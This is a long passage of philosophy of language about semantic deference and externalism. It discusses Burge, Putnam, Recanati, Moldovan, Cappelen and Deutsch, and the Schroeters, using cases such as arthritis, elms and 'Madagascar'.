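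Cohnitz and Haukioja think many of the first reactions in the other experiments could be errors. One of them remembers saying, as a first-year student, that the liquid on Twin Earth was water, and soon realising he had been wrong. They say their colleagues and students often report the same experience. This is weak evidence, because a comment from an older student may have prompted the change. Someone who learns what philosophers are expected to say about Twin Earth isn't necessarily discovering what he meant all along. It would be better to give people time to reconsider, without telling them which answer to prefer, and check whether their answers converged.

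If speakers' classifications didn't converge, it wouldn't follow that "water" has two references. Devitt and Porter argue that a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it in each of two ways, as they do with "bat". Nobody seems to use "water" like that outside a laboratory. For such words, Devitt and Porter prefer the hybrid theory, on which it is indeterminate whether "water" applies to a substance that has only the appearance of water or only its structure. They also doubt that one theory fits every kind term. Biologists probably use "echidna" for whatever shares a certain ancestry or inner nature, and "predator" for anything that preys on other animals. Ordinary people care about salmon mostly as food, so looks and taste may matter more than genes to what they call "salmon".

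The refined account can accept all this, because it lets each word have its own function. But it has to give up the assumption that every kind term has a sharp extension that full information would reveal. This makes no difference for most of what people call "water" or "salmon", because appearance and underlying nature match. It does matter for the genetically altered fish, which a speaker could know everything about and still have no settled way to classify.

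## Deference to experts and to the language community

A shopper who can't decide whether a genetically altered fish is salmon may ask a biologist and accept the answer. If she defers only epistemically, which means believing what better informed people say about a subject, she believes on the biologist's word that the fish is salmon. She may also defer semantically, which means using a word with whatever reference it has when certain other people use it. If she defers semantically to biologists, her word "salmon" already referred to whatever they use it for before she asked.

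Deference to experts and deference to the language community often occur together. *Deferential Utterances* (2005), a paper by Stojanovic, De Brabanter, Nicolas and Villanueva Fernández included in Villanueva Fernández's thesis *Ascriptions with an Attitude* (2006), separates them with the case of Tim, whose doctor tells him "You have myositis". Tim understands only that this has something to do with the pain in his calves. At home he tells his mother that he has myositis and that it is nothing serious. He defers epistemically for both claims, because he has only the doctor's word for them. But he relies on English speakers in general, not this doctor, for what "myositis" stands for. If the diagnosis were wrong, his statement would be false but not meaningless, as Moldovan (2016) says of a similar case in *Deference and Stereotypes*. When Tim complains that his calves hurt, he doesn't defer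 to the doctor at all, since he knows best whether they hurt.

Epistemic deference doesn't require words. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, gives the example of following a silent hunter who knows how to read deer tracks.

A speaker can also believe one person while using a word as other people do. Andrew Woodfield imagined a schoolboy, Alf, whose teacher has told him that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. (A synecdoche names a part to mean the whole, as in "all hands on deck".) The teacher actually uses the word for metonymies, a wider class of figures. A linguist then tells Alf that Cicero used very few synecdoches, and Alf accepts this. If Alf's word had the same reference as his teacher's, he and the linguist were talking about different things, and Alf didn't need to take anything back. Thuns replies that Alf deferred epistemically first to his teacher and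 then to the linguist, but deferred semantically to experts in rhetoric throughout. This explains why Alf seems to have made a false claim and then withdrawn it.

### What the arthritis patient defers to

Burge's patient gave up the belief that he had arthritis in his thigh when his doctor told him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. This could have been purely epistemic deference. He may have thought the doctor was telling him a medical fact about a disease he could already think about, and believed it as he would have believed a report on his blood pressure.

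In *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023) say that a speaker who defers semantically may defer to a definition experts have settled on, to the way the community uses the word, or to the nature of the thing itself. Their example of deference to common usage is "game", because no expert definition governs what people call a game. Their example of deference to the nature of the thing is "water".

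It sounds odd to say that people defer to a liquid such as water. De Brabanter and Leclercq explain that people defer provisionally to today's scientists, and ultimately to whichever future scientists have the last word on what the liquid is. These scientists matter because of what they know about water, not because they have authority over the word. De Brabanter and Leclercq don't count people's reliance on dictionaries and parents as a further kind of semantic deference. They think people trust a dictionary only because they believe it follows the right source.

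The patient would have accepted the correction whichever of the three he was deferring to, because he had no reason to think that they disagreed. To tell them apart, one has to suppose that they do disagree, and ask what would make him go back to his original claim:

| What the patient learns later | He goes back to "I have arthritis in my thigh" if he defers to |
|---|---|
| Medical textbooks define "arthritis" to include ailments of the thigh, though most people use the word only for joints | the experts' definition |
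| Most people use the word for ailments of the thigh too, though textbooks restrict it to joints | common usage |
| The ailment in his thigh has the same underlying nature as the one in his wrists, though textbooks and most people restrict the word to joints | the nature of the disease |

In his story, Burge doesn't say how the patient would react to any of these discoveries. The patient might return to his claim in two of the cases, or not know what to say in any of them. De Brabanter and Leclercq also expect what people defer to to vary from word to word, and from person to person for the same word.

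In *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, De Brabanter and Leclercq describe a planned survey that asks whether people would revise a statement such as "An emu is a bird". One condition draws attention to how the community uses the word, another to what the experts say, and a third to the world as it is. In the third, participants read that future discoveries have forced scientists to exclude some species that we now call birds. If participants change their answers substantially, De Brabanter and Leclercq will take them to be deferring to the nature of birds. They also plan to test words that few philosophers would call natural kind terms, such as "summer" and "contract". The survey was still at the pre-test stage when they described it, so they had no results.

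Even clear results would be hard to interpret, because participants in the third condition learn about the nature of birds from a story about scientists. Someone who stops calling emus birds may be deferring to the nature of birds, or she may think that biologists have changed the definition and that she ought to follow them. The experiments by Jylkkä and colleagues, in which most people reclassified samples after learning that the samples' underlying nature differed from what they had first been told, have a similar limitation. They suggest that people classify things according to information about hidden structure, but they don't show whether people care about the structure itself or about what experts say about it.

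### The deferential operator

François Recanati has proposed an account of how a person can think about something by relying on other people's use of a word. In *Deferential Concepts* (2000), he changes Burge's story so that the patient is a woman with no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor says "You have arthritis", and she goes home and tells her husband "I have arthritis". Keith Donnellan had suggested that such a person believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati thinks she believes exactly what the doctor believes, but thinks of the disease in a different way.

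He represents her way of thinking of it with a deferential operator, R, which works like quotation marks in the mind. If *s* is a word and *x* is the person or community to whom the thinker defers, then R turns *s* into a concept, R*x*(*s*), with the following property:

*the content of* R*x*(*s*) *= the content that s has for x*

The content of "arthritis" is what it contributes to the truth or falsity of a thought. Here, that content is the disease. The woman's concept stands for arthritis because the doctor's word does.

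Recanati compares this with "I" and "you". The doctor's "you" and the woman's "I" both refer to the woman, but by different rules. By rule, "I" refers to whoever says "I", yet her statement is about her, not the word "I". Similarly, her concept refers by rule to what the doctor calls "arthritis", yet her thought is about the disease, not the word. In *Modes of presentation* (2001), Recanati argues that deferential concepts are tied to communication just as the concepts of here and now are tied to perception.

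Treating the word as part of the rule and not of the content has the advantage of letting a man who can't tell elms from beeches truly say that elms would have been elms even if we had given their name to beeches. If "elm" meant "tree that people call an elm", it would apply to beeches in a possible world where people call beeches "elms".

The operator also needs a value for *x*, and Recanati says that it involves a tacit reference to *x*. If the woman had to pick out the doctor in thought, the account would explain her reference to arthritis by her reference to the doctor, and the regress that arises for intentions would begin again. The comparison with "I" suggests an answer, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking, even if she doesn't pick herself out in thought. Perhaps *x* is likewise whoever the woman got the word from. But Alf got his word from a teacher who misused it, so in his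 case *x* has to be a wider group, and something must determine which group it is.

Woodfield accepts that there is a deferential operator, but thinks it applies only in special cases. In one of his examples, someone looks at a Czech menu and says "For lunch I shall have 'kachna'" without knowing that the word means duck. This person is aware of not understanding the word, whereas Burge's patient knows a good deal about arthritis and believes he fully understands the word. Woodfield adds that people come to understand words gradually, but a word is either in quotation marks or not. If learners began with a concept in mental quotation marks and ended with an ordinary concept of ducks, they would have to switch at some moment, and there doesn't seem to be such a moment.

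Recanati concedes both points. He first considers dropping the operator for ordinary cases and saying that a word the thinker doesn't understand receives a deferential interpretation by default. He rejects this because he thinks a thought can't contain an uninterpreted symbol, and the proposal requires the word to be in the thought before it is interpreted. He concludes that public words are themselves concepts. Someone who picks up the word "elm" automatically acquires a concept whose content depends on other people's use of it. As she learns to recognise elms, that concept gradually merges with one based on how they look.

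Recanati admits that he doesn't know how to describe the merging. This matters because the two concepts don't always stand for the same thing. The man who calls beeches "elm" got the word from people who use it for elms, but he has learned to recognise the look of a beech. Unless Recanati specifies which concept prevails, we can't tell from his account what the man's word refers to. The account does explain how deference could work without an intention, since a person can acquire a concept automatically.

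### When everyone defers to someone else

Suppose that A uses "elm" with whatever reference it has for B, B uses it with whatever reference it has for C, and C uses it with whatever reference it has for A. If *c*(A) is the content of the word for A, then:

*c*(A) = *c*(B)

*c*(B) = *c*(C)

*c*(C) = *c*(A)

These equations imply that the word has the same content for all three people, but they don't determine what that content is. They are true whether everyone refers to elms, beeches or teapots. Since nothing else connects these people's word with any of those things, it refers to nothing. Adding more people to the circle doesn't give the word a referent, and neither does replacing the circle with an endless line of people who each defer to the next. But if C can recognise elms and stops deferring to A, then *c*(C) is elms, and so are *c*(B) and *c*(A).

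Recanati's Groundedness Thesis says that a chain of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring. This person must be able to pick out typical samples in normal surroundings, an ability Recanati calls a basic concept. She needn't know any science, since people could tell water from gin and olive oil long before chemistry. We rely on chemists for the hidden nature of water, but this kind of deference doesn't have to end with anyone. If every chemist relied on another chemist about the composition of water, the word "water" would still refer to water.

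In an example of Woodfield's that Thuns recounts, the members of a sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", but nobody in the sect understands the phrase, not even the guru. The members may sincerely defer to one another, but this does not give the phrase a content, because the chain of deference never reaches anyone who understands it.

Woodfield nevertheless rejects the Groundedness Thesis, because experts often defer to each other with no clear stopping point. Several scientists working on a disease may each rely on the others for different reasons. Recanati replies that these scientists defer to each other's judgements, whereas his thesis is about cases in which the content of what someone says depends on other people.

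This reply is probably right about most scientists, but the thesis still seems too strong. Suppose A knows the leaves of elms, B knows the bark and C knows the seeds, and each would let the others overrule him about everything else. None of them could reliably pick out an elm alone, but together they can, so it is natural to say that their word refers to elms. They defer to one another in a circle, but each also contributes something besides deference. A better requirement would be that the group as a whole have some connection with elms besides deference, even if every member sometimes defers.

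Thuns argues that even the whole community of experts can't supply what the Groundedness Thesis requires. Experts once thought that fire was an element, and today's experts may be equally wrong about other things. If their definitions had to supply the content of our words, only a perfect community of future experts could do it. Thuns finds this too much to believe, so he rejects the thesis and suggests that many of our terms are indeterminate. He points out that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to other reptiles, yet people don't call birds reptiles. If usage had followed the science, people could now be saying that birds had been reptiles all along, which Thuns would regard as an illusion about what "reptile" used to mean.

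Thuns's argument is a good one against the view that experts supply a definition, but Recanati requires only someone who can pick out samples, and people can point to a fire without having a correct theory of fire. Recanati still has to explain why the samples determine one extension and not another, which is the qua problem again. Thuns's argument is more successful for words like "justice" and "democracy", where the experts disagree about which things are samples.

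If everyone who defers depends on someone who is connected with elms by something other than deference, then deference can pass on a word's reference but can't create it. For people who can recognise elms, the word must get its reference in another way, such as through their own dispositions. Anyone who thinks that dispositions fail to fix reference for experts can't use deference to explain how it is fixed.

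### Does deferring require an intention?

Deference might still fix reference without intentions for the many people who can't recognise elms. *Deferential Utterances* distinguishes two kinds of semantic deference. In one, deliberate deference, a speaker uses features of the situation to show whose usage she is following, and wants her audience to notice. For example, Tineke and Jan laugh about a bogus doctor who misapplied "arthritis". The next morning, Tineke has a headache, tells Jan that she has a bad case of arthritis and asks for aspirin. She is borrowing the bogus doctor's use of the word to say that she has a hangover. Deliberate deference doesn't have to change what a word stands for. When Kate, who knows no law, says that the defendant's crime was not "a felony, as the judge put it", "felony" has its ordinary English reference.

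Default deference requires no such signals. According to Villanueva Fernández and his co-authors, it occurs in every communicative act, usually without the speaker or the hearer noticing. In a passage that Moldovan quotes, they add that in most cases the speaker doesn't intend to defer. They allow that she may be well aware of what she is doing, so the distinction isn't between conscious and unconscious deference. A woman who says she has a headache defers by default to English speakers for what "headache" means, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

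Moldovan disagrees. He argues that deference is always intentional, because people can try to defer and fail. He describes three ways in which this can happen:

1. In an example from Burge, a man thinks that "orangutan" applies to a fruit drink, and says that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. He wants to use the word as English speakers do, but Moldovan holds that his use is too unusual for it to refer to orangutans.
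2. A learner of English believes that "clorange" is the word for a soda that tastes of orange but contains no orange juice. She wants to use the word with its English meaning, but there is no such word.
3. Someone with ties to both Europe and the United States says "When it comes to same-sex marriage I am a liberal". She doesn't know that people who call themselves liberals in Europe tend to be more conservative on this issue than those who do so in the United States. She means whatever experts in "the community" mean by the word, but she has mistakenly assumed that there is only one community.

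Moldovan says that we can describe these cases properly only by saying that the speaker intended to defer but failed. If so, he thinks, it is natural to say that people who defer successfully also have this intention. He doesn't claim that the intention is conscious. People who pick up their keys without thinking when they leave the house still do it intentionally.

But cases where deference fails don't show that it depends on an intention where it succeeds. Many firms enrol new employees in a pension scheme by default. An employee who has never thought about pensions won't be in a scheme if her firm has none, or if it has two and its rules don't settle which one she joins. This doesn't show that employees of other firms intended to join theirs. Similarly, a defender of default deference can say that a word takes its reference from the community's use of it if there is exactly one such use.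 There is none for "clorange" and more than one for "liberal". The orangutan case is less clear, because one could say that the man made an absurd statement about orangutans without believing it. Burge used the example to make a point about the man's beliefs, not his words.

Moldovan seems to assume that a default must hold in all circumstances. He contrasts deference with the movement of air particles, which speakers cannot avoid causing. But the pension scheme shows that a default can have conditions and let people opt out. A speaker can also opt out of deferring, for example by announcing that she will use "elm" for any tree in her garden.

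Moldovan could reply that deference is intentional because speakers can opt out of it. He quotes David Lewis's remark that a habit "may be under the agent's rational control". But people can hold their breath, and it doesn't follow that they intend to take every breath. Picking up one's keys is different, because people do it to get back into the house. Deferring could have a similar purpose, since a speaker who ignored what others mean by a word would often be misunderstood. That explains why deferring is sensible, but it doesn't show that each speaker intends to defer.

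### A parrot, a child and a carburettor

A parrot that says "elm" doesn't intend to defer to anyone, so on Moldovan's view its squawk doesn't get a reference by deference. The default view seems to imply that it does, since the parrot hasn't opted out of deferring. Defenders of the default view can answer that default deference occurs only in communicative acts, and that the parrot isn't performing one. This answer is plausible, but they still have to explain what makes something a communicative act. If communicating requires the kind of intentions Grice described, default deference requires intentions too, though not an intention to defer.

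Moldovan also mentions a child who is only beginning to speak and imitates the sounds she hears. She is in much the same position as the parrot. But a slightly older child might call both dogs and cats "dog", and stop calling a cat "dog" when her father tells her "No, that's a cat". It is natural to say that she was using the English word and made a mistake. Moldovan would have to say that she unconsciously intends to use the word as other people do. She could have an intention without being aware of it, but she may lack the concepts this one requires, such as the concept of what other people use a word for, so default deference explains her case better.

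The third speaker is fluent in English but has never come across the word "carburettor", and asks what a carburettor is. She knows nothing of the word's stereotype, Putnam's term for the conventional, possibly mistaken ideas people associate with a kind. The stereotype of an elm might be only that it is a common deciduous tree. Putnam thought nobody could use the word "tiger" correctly, except by accident, without knowing a good deal about tigers or about how people conceive of them. Using a name like "Sanders" correctly doesn't require such knowledge.

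Moldovan holds that a speaker must know the stereotype to defer successfully, because otherwise we can't interpret what the speaker says. If a beginner repeats "I have seen tigers in the street today" with no idea what any of the words stand for, it would be misleading to report that he was talking about tigers. Moldovan extends this to the woman who asks about carburettors, comparing her to someone who practises hitting a shuttlecock and knows nothing else about badminton. She is using the word in a loose sense, just as that person is playing badminton in a loose sense.

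This seems too strict. Suppose a mechanic phones the woman, and she tells her husband, who knows about cars, "The carburettor is broken". He learns from her that the carburettor is broken, and it is hard to see how he could if her word stood for nothing. By now she can guess that a carburettor is part of a car, but that is no more than Tim knew about myositis. If so little knowledge is enough, a stereotype probably does little to help fix reference. Moldovan notes that Devitt sees no reason to demand more knowledge for kind terms than for names. Recanati accepts that people may say that someone doesn't understand the word "tiger" if she knows only that tigers are large felines called "tigers", but he holds that her concept still has a definite extension.

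Even if Moldovan were right about the carburettor case, it wouldn't support his main claim. The woman clearly intends to use the word as other people do, and he holds that she doesn't succeed. This would show that an intention to defer isn't sufficient, which counts against Gareth Evans's view that a manifest intention to take part in a practice is enough. To show that the intention is *necessary*, Moldovan would need a speaker who fails to refer because she lacks it. The parrot doesn't show this, because it lacks nearly everything else that speakers have as well as the intention.

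### Deference as a disposition to accept correction

Moldovan and his opponents agree that people who defer are disposed to accept correction, but Moldovan also requires the intention. Thuns suggests that default deference may be no more than a disposition to defer. In *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, De Brabanter and Leclercq define semantic deference as being disposed to use words in line with the community's norms and consenting to correction when one doesn't. By this definition, the child who stops calling the cat "dog" defers and the parrot doesn't, and we don't need to decide whether the child has an unconscious intention.

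The proposal also makes deference part of the refined dispositional account, because how other people use "elm" is one of the facts that could lead someone to stop applying it to beeches. Burge's patient would have been disposed to accept correction even if he had died before the doctor could correct him.

But people also accept corrections they shouldn't. If the doctor had lied and said that arthritis was a skin disease, the patient would probably have believed him, but that would not have made the patient's word refer to a skin disease. The dispositionalist therefore has to say which corrections count. It would be circular to count only those from people who know what "arthritis" refers to. On the refined account, the dispositionalist can instead count only the corrections the patient would still accept if he knew the doctor was lying, but must then assume that the patient can already think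 about doctors and lies.

The disposition also has to be one of deferring to other people's use of the word, not just to their knowledge of the things it refers to. A woman who hears "That isn't an elm" may accept this only because she believes the speaker knows more than she does about the tree. This is epistemic deference, and it doesn't show that what her word refers to depends on how anyone else uses it. A better test is a case in which she learns only that other people don't call the tree an elm. She is treating their use of the word as the standard for hers if she then says that she was wrong to call it one, but not if she says only that they use the word differently.

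De Brabanter and Leclercq describe two parents who disagree about whether their son is a geek. One says he is, because he is always playing computer games and chatting with other players. The other says he isn't, because he has no interest in programming. If neither parent defers to anyone about what "geek" means, each may be using the word in a slightly different sense, and both may be right.

This is harder to say about the names of vegetables. Thuns gives the example of a man who mixes up "courgette" and "cucumber". He puts cucumbers in the fridge and says there are courgettes in it. Thuns says that his statement is false, however much he argues. Suppose that this man is too vain to accept correction. Perhaps he is still disposed to accept it and his vanity stops the disposition from showing, as a glass in thick packaging is still fragile. But suppose he would also refuse when he was calm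 and had nobody to impress. If his statement is false even then, his willingness to accept correction is not what made "courgette" stand for courgettes when he used it.

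## Shared reference without any state of deference

The vain man who insists that his cucumbers are courgettes still seems to refer to courgettes when he says "courgette", even though he would never accept correction. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, hold that speakers can share a word's reference without any of them deferring. They call this view pure externalism. They think externalists went wrong by adding requirements about the speaker's state of mind. One is that non-experts share the reference of certain terms only if they defer to experts. Another is that a speaker uses a word with the reference it has in her language only if she intends to. Both make shared reference depend on a shared mental state, much as the description theory made it depend on shared beliefs.

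### What Putnam and Burge required

Philosophers often attribute the requirement about experts to Putnam and Burge. Cappelen and Deutsch think this is a misreading and point out that neither man's famous paper uses the word "deference". Putnam says that an ordinary speaker can rely on people who can recognise gold. Cappelen and Deutsch take him to mean only that the speaker may have to ask one of these people whether something is gold.

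They are only partly right about Putnam. He wrote that we could hardly use words like "elm" and "aluminum" if nobody could recognise elms and aluminum. He also held that "the sociolinguistic state of the collective linguistic body" fixes the extension of such a word. So he thought that experts help to fix reference, as well as helping people find out what is gold. But he described this as a fact about the community, and said that the average speaker acquires nothing that fixes the extension, so his account doesn't require each speaker to have an attitude of deference.

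The crucial step in Burge's argument is to stipulate a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that a proper name would do just as well, and their example involves no experts. Max knows the name of a doorman in Hoboken and little else about him. If the doorman's identical twin had received the name and taken the job instead, everything could have seemed the same to Max, but he would have been talking about the twin.

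Other readers disagree. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) attributes to Burge the claim that someone who only partly understands a term expresses the standard concept because he is willing to defer. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, say that for Burge the patient's readiness to accept correction helps justify saying that he has thoughts about arthritis. In Burge's example, the patient does accept his doctor's correction. But this could be evidence that his thoughts were already about arthritis, without being what made them so.

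Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, recounts Burge's later example of someone who plainly doesn't defer. She knows perfectly well how people use the word "sofa", but comes to believe that sofas are really religious artefacts or works of art, not furniture for sitting on. She thinks everybody else is wrong, yet her theory is still about sofas.

### Who the experts are

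If sharing the reference of "arthritis" requires deference to experts, we need to know who the experts are. It is hard to see how a specialist who speaks only Mandarin could affect what an English word stands for. A linguist may know the history of the word but nothing about joints. Even an English-speaking doctor, the obvious candidate, could misuse the word. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine a leading researcher who speaks English as a second language and thinks that "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. To exclude her, we have to define the experts as people who both know about arthritis and use the word correctly. But if correct use is part of what makes someone an expert, the experts can't be what determines correct use.

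A defender could avoid this circle by pointing out that most English-speaking doctors use "arthritis" for inflammation of the joints, and that this largely explains why dictionaries and patients do too. The defender can then call the researcher's use unusual without first saying what the word correctly applies to. This seems a good reply, but it makes doctors important because their use has influenced everyone else's, which doesn't require anyone to defer to them.

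Cappelen and Deutsch then describe several people who they think share the reference of a word without deferring to experts:

1. A man wants to defer to experts on arthritis, but thinks that religious gurus are the experts.
2. A woman knows who the experts are but misunderstands deference. She thinks, for example, that it is enough to say "yes" to whatever they say.
3. Some speakers have no experts to defer to. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If it had crashed, people could still have used "quotation" for quotation.
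4. A rebel thinks that experts are part of a machinery of repression, and refuses to defer to them.

These cases are convincing evidence against the claim that every speaker must defer to genuine experts, but weaker evidence against semantic deference. The gurus may use "arthritis" for arthritis while believing nonsense about its causes, in which case a man who uses the word as they do also refers to arthritis. The woman may defer without knowing what deference is, just as people digested food before they knew how digestion worked. The rebel refuses to defer epistemically, since he won't believe what doctors say about arthritis, but he can contradict them only if he uses the word for the same thing they do.

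The case of quotation is stronger, and Greenberg has a better example of the same kind. When Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. Nobody else understood the concept any better, so if he was thinking about limits, he wasn't doing so by deferring to someone who had mastered it. A critic could say that describing Newton as thinking about limits is only a convenient way of talking. Greenberg replies that people would say this mainly because they believe deference can explain the other cases of incomplete understanding, and he denies that it can.

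His argument is about theories on which having a concept requires certain dispositions. Suppose thinking about jazz requires a disposition to respond to jazz with a particular mental symbol. A woman who can't recognise jazz would change her mind whenever a knowledgeable friend corrected her. But she doesn't have the friend's disposition, because the friend may be absent, too polite to correct her, or tired and mistaken. At best she responds to her friend's corrections rather than to jazz itself. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how both experts and learners have a concept by their dispositions to apply a word. It doesn't affect Recanati's account, on which the woman's concept takes over the content that the word has for other people.

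### The linguist and the anarchist

Cappelen and Deutsch also reject Kripke's condition that someone learning a name must intend to keep its reference. They also reject the more general requirement that a speaker must at some point intend to use a word with the reference it has in her language.

Cappelen and Deutsch offer two counterexamples. One is a fictional linguist, a cruder version of Noam Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is incoherent. He never intends to refer to the same thing as anyone else, because he doesn't believe anybody refers to anything. The other is Alfred, an anarchist, who asks his neighbour about the noise at night. The neighbour says they have a newborn, Alpha, who often wakes up. Alfred has read *Naming and Necessity* and has trained himself not to form the intention Kripke describes. He then says things like "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much". Cappelen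 and Deutsch conclude that he is talking about Alpha without intending to preserve the reference of her name.

Alfred is clearly talking about Alpha, but it is less clear that he lacks the intention Kripke requires. He wants to complain about a particular baby and uses "Alpha" to do it, so he intends to use the name for her, and she is the person his neighbour uses it for. He does lack an intention to use the name for *whoever his neighbour uses it for*. But if Kripke's condition requires only that he intend to use it for the baby, Alfred meets it, even if he calls himself a free spirit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that he has acquired a concept of Alpha from his neighbour and expresses it with the name "Alpha", and that this is enough for an implicit intention. They could say much the same about the linguist, since someone who denies that anything refers may still want to talk about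 particular things.

The two cases therefore show that speakers don't need intentions about reference or about other speakers, but not that they can do without implicit intentions. Cappelen and Deutsch could accept this, because an intention to talk about a baby isn't an attitude of deference to anyone.

It also matters that Alfred can hear Alpha through the wall. Suppose his neighbour had instead told him that the elms in the park were dying, and Alfred, who can't tell an elm from a beech, repeated this at work. He could think about elms only through a word he had just heard. He would still seem to be talking about elms, but it would be much harder to find an intention about elms that didn't already depend on his having adopted his neighbour's word.

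### Deference as behaviour

An opponent could say that Alfred's opinions about himself don't matter, because people's behaviour shows whether they defer. Cappelen and Deutsch know of no account of which behaviour this would be. They reply that whatever behaviour someone proposes, they can stipulate that Alfred refuses to do it and does something else instead. They conjecture that no cluster of behaviour is necessary for reference.

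This reply fails as it stands, because they can stipulate what Alfred does but not that "Alpha" still refers to the baby when he does it. Suppose his neighbour tells him "That isn't Alpha you can hear, it's her cousin", and Alfred answers that he calls whoever is making the noise "Alpha", and would say the same if it were a cat. He now seems to have a name of his own that merely sounds like the baby's.

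The man with the cucumbers also refuses correction, so he doesn't meet even the weakest definition of deference that Greenberg considers, which requires a speaker to belong to a community and not insist stubbornly on a deviant usage. But he thinks that he and his critics disagree about which vegetables are courgettes, and they couldn't disagree about that if he had given the word a use of his own. So perhaps a speaker doesn't have to defer to other people, but does have to take them to be talking about the same thing as he is when they use the word.

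### "Madagascar"

Pure externalism needs a way to distinguish continuing a practice from starting a new one. When somebody calls his aardvark "Napoleon", we can say he has started a new practice because he meant to, but this explanation doesn't work for "Madagascar", where nobody meant to start one.

Gareth Evans used the case as an objection to Kripke, and *Proper name change* (1998) sets out his reasoning. Marco Polo was the newcomer who mistakenly applied the mainland's name to the island. A chain of communication runs from the mainland through him to us, so Kripke's picture implies that we are referring to the mainland. But we use the name for the island. Since Marco Polo meant to follow local usage, the case also suggests that intending to preserve a name's reference isn't enough to preserve it.

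Kripke replied that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the earlier intention to preserve the name's reference. He added that one must distinguish an intention to use a name for an object from a mere belief that the object alone has a certain property, but left that distinction for further work. Without it, people's belief that Gödel alone proved incompleteness could make "Gödel" refer to Schmidt in Kripke's story.

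*Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive change came in the sixteenth century. It explains the difference between the Madagascar and Gödel cases by distinguishing *de re* from *de dicto* beliefs and intentions. A *de re* belief is about a particular thing, while a *de dicto* belief is about whatever fits a description. Sailors who had landed on Madagascar could have *de re* beliefs about the island. Someone who has only heard that Gödel proved a theorem has no *de re* belief about Schmidt, only a belief involving a description that fits him.

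In response to Kripke's reply, Cappelen and Deutsch make the simpler point that even if an intention can change what a name refers to, it doesn't follow that anyone needs an intention to keep its reference the same. They are right, and their point agrees with Swain's view of established names.

Cappelen and Deutsch also doubt that a present intention explains what happened to "Madagascar". Marco Polo was confused about local usage and didn't decide to stop following it. And present intentions don't usually change what a name refers to. In Kripke's example, Mary's word "Jones" still refers to Jones, although the man she wants to talk about is Smith. Cappelen and Deutsch suggest that the reference of a name like "Madagascar" may change gradually if enough speakers make the same mistake for long enough, which wouldn't require them to intend to defer.

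But this doesn't tell us when the change happens. The first European who pointed at the island and said "That is Madagascar" presumably said something false, whereas a tourist who says it today is right. Both want to talk about the island and mean to use the name as other people do. The difference must be in what the community came to do with the name in between, such as putting it on charts and using it in sailing directions. Cappelen and Deutsch don't say how much of this is enough.

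In *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, Santambrogio (2014) claims that the old name never changed its referent and that people created a new name instead. This would preserve the rule that a name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker. But it would also mean that people created a name without knowing it, and we would still have to explain what they did to create it.

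### How uses of a word belong together

The Schroeters explain what it is to treat other people's words as about the same thing as one's own. When Burge's patient, whom they call Bert, hears his doctor say that arthritis is a disease of the joints, he immediately takes this to be about what he has been calling "arthritis". He would do the same if his guru told him that doctors are not experts on arthritis. He doesn't first check whether the speaker identifies the disease the way he does.

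Something similar happens within one person's thinking. Someone who thinks that Hesperus is bright, and then that Hesperus is setting, needs no evidence that both thoughts are about the same thing, but she would need evidence that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though both names refer to Venus. Schroeter and Schroeter attribute this difference to unconscious mental mechanisms.

On their binding model, two uses of a word express the same concept because causal and historical links connect them. These links run through each person's memory and through conversations to other speakers, past and present. Members of a family likewise belong together because of how they are related, whether or not they look alike. The linked uses form a tradition, which has a reference as a whole, and each use normally inherits that reference.

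This explains Alfred well. He picked up "Alpha" from his neighbour and takes what the neighbour says about Alpha to be about the child he complains about. He doesn't have to intend to defer or be disposed to give way. If he starts using "Alpha" for whatever makes the noise, and no longer cares whether the neighbour is talking about the same thing, he has left the tradition.

The Schroeters contrast this with a matching model, on which two people share a concept only if they use the same criterion to identify what it applies to. Deference makes it harder to share concepts on that model. Putnam's criterion for elms might be "whatever tree experts call 'elm'", but the experts themselves use a different criterion, so he wouldn't share their concept. Two people who both defer to tree experts wouldn't share a concept either if they would trust different people in some imaginary situation. All of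 them could still refer to the same trees, so the argument bears more directly on whether people share concepts than on whether their words share a reference.

The binding model isn't quite pure externalism, because hearing a word as being about the same thing as one's own is still a state of the hearer. Cappelen and Deutsch, by contrast, say that speakers don't need to share any beliefs or attitudes. The hearer's state isn't an intention, though, and it doesn't require any thoughts about language. It also lets the Schroeters distinguish a parrot from a child who is learning to talk, because the parrot presumably doesn't take its owner's remarks to be about anything.

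"Madagascar" is also a problem for the binding model. At every stage, speakers took each other's uses of the name to be about the same place, yet its reference changed. The Schroeters therefore add that linked uses express the same concept only if nothing defeats the presumption that they refer to the same thing. They acknowledge that they still have to say what would defeat it. They also mention a worry that on accounts like theirs, A may share a concept with B, and B with C, although A doesn't share it with C. "Madagascar" seems to be such a case, since each generation apparently shared a concept with the next, but the earliest speakers were talking about the mainland and the latest are talking about the island.

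The model also implies that people on Twin Earth share none of our concepts, since nothing links their uses of words with ours. The Schroeters accept this because they think every systematic theory of concepts will conflict with some of our ordinary ways of speaking.

The Schroeters mention several things that might give a tradition its reference in the first place, including what causes people to use the word, the dispositions that go with it and the interests it serves. Accounts of the individual speaker appeal to the same things and face the same problem of error. If everyone in a tradition sometimes calls cows "horse" in the dark, an account still has to explain what makes that a mistake.

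### A practice with no common feature

Cappelen and Deutsch take their positive picture from a passage they quote from Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). Williamson asks what makes many different events part of the history of a single thing, such as a tree, a person or a word. He answers that it is mainly how they are causally related, rarely their similarity, and almost never a feature they all share. Events in the head and events in the heart are both part of a person's life, although they play different roles. Similarly, a doctor, her confused patient and a rebel who distrusts doctors can all take part in the practice of using "arthritis" without sharing any belief or attitude.

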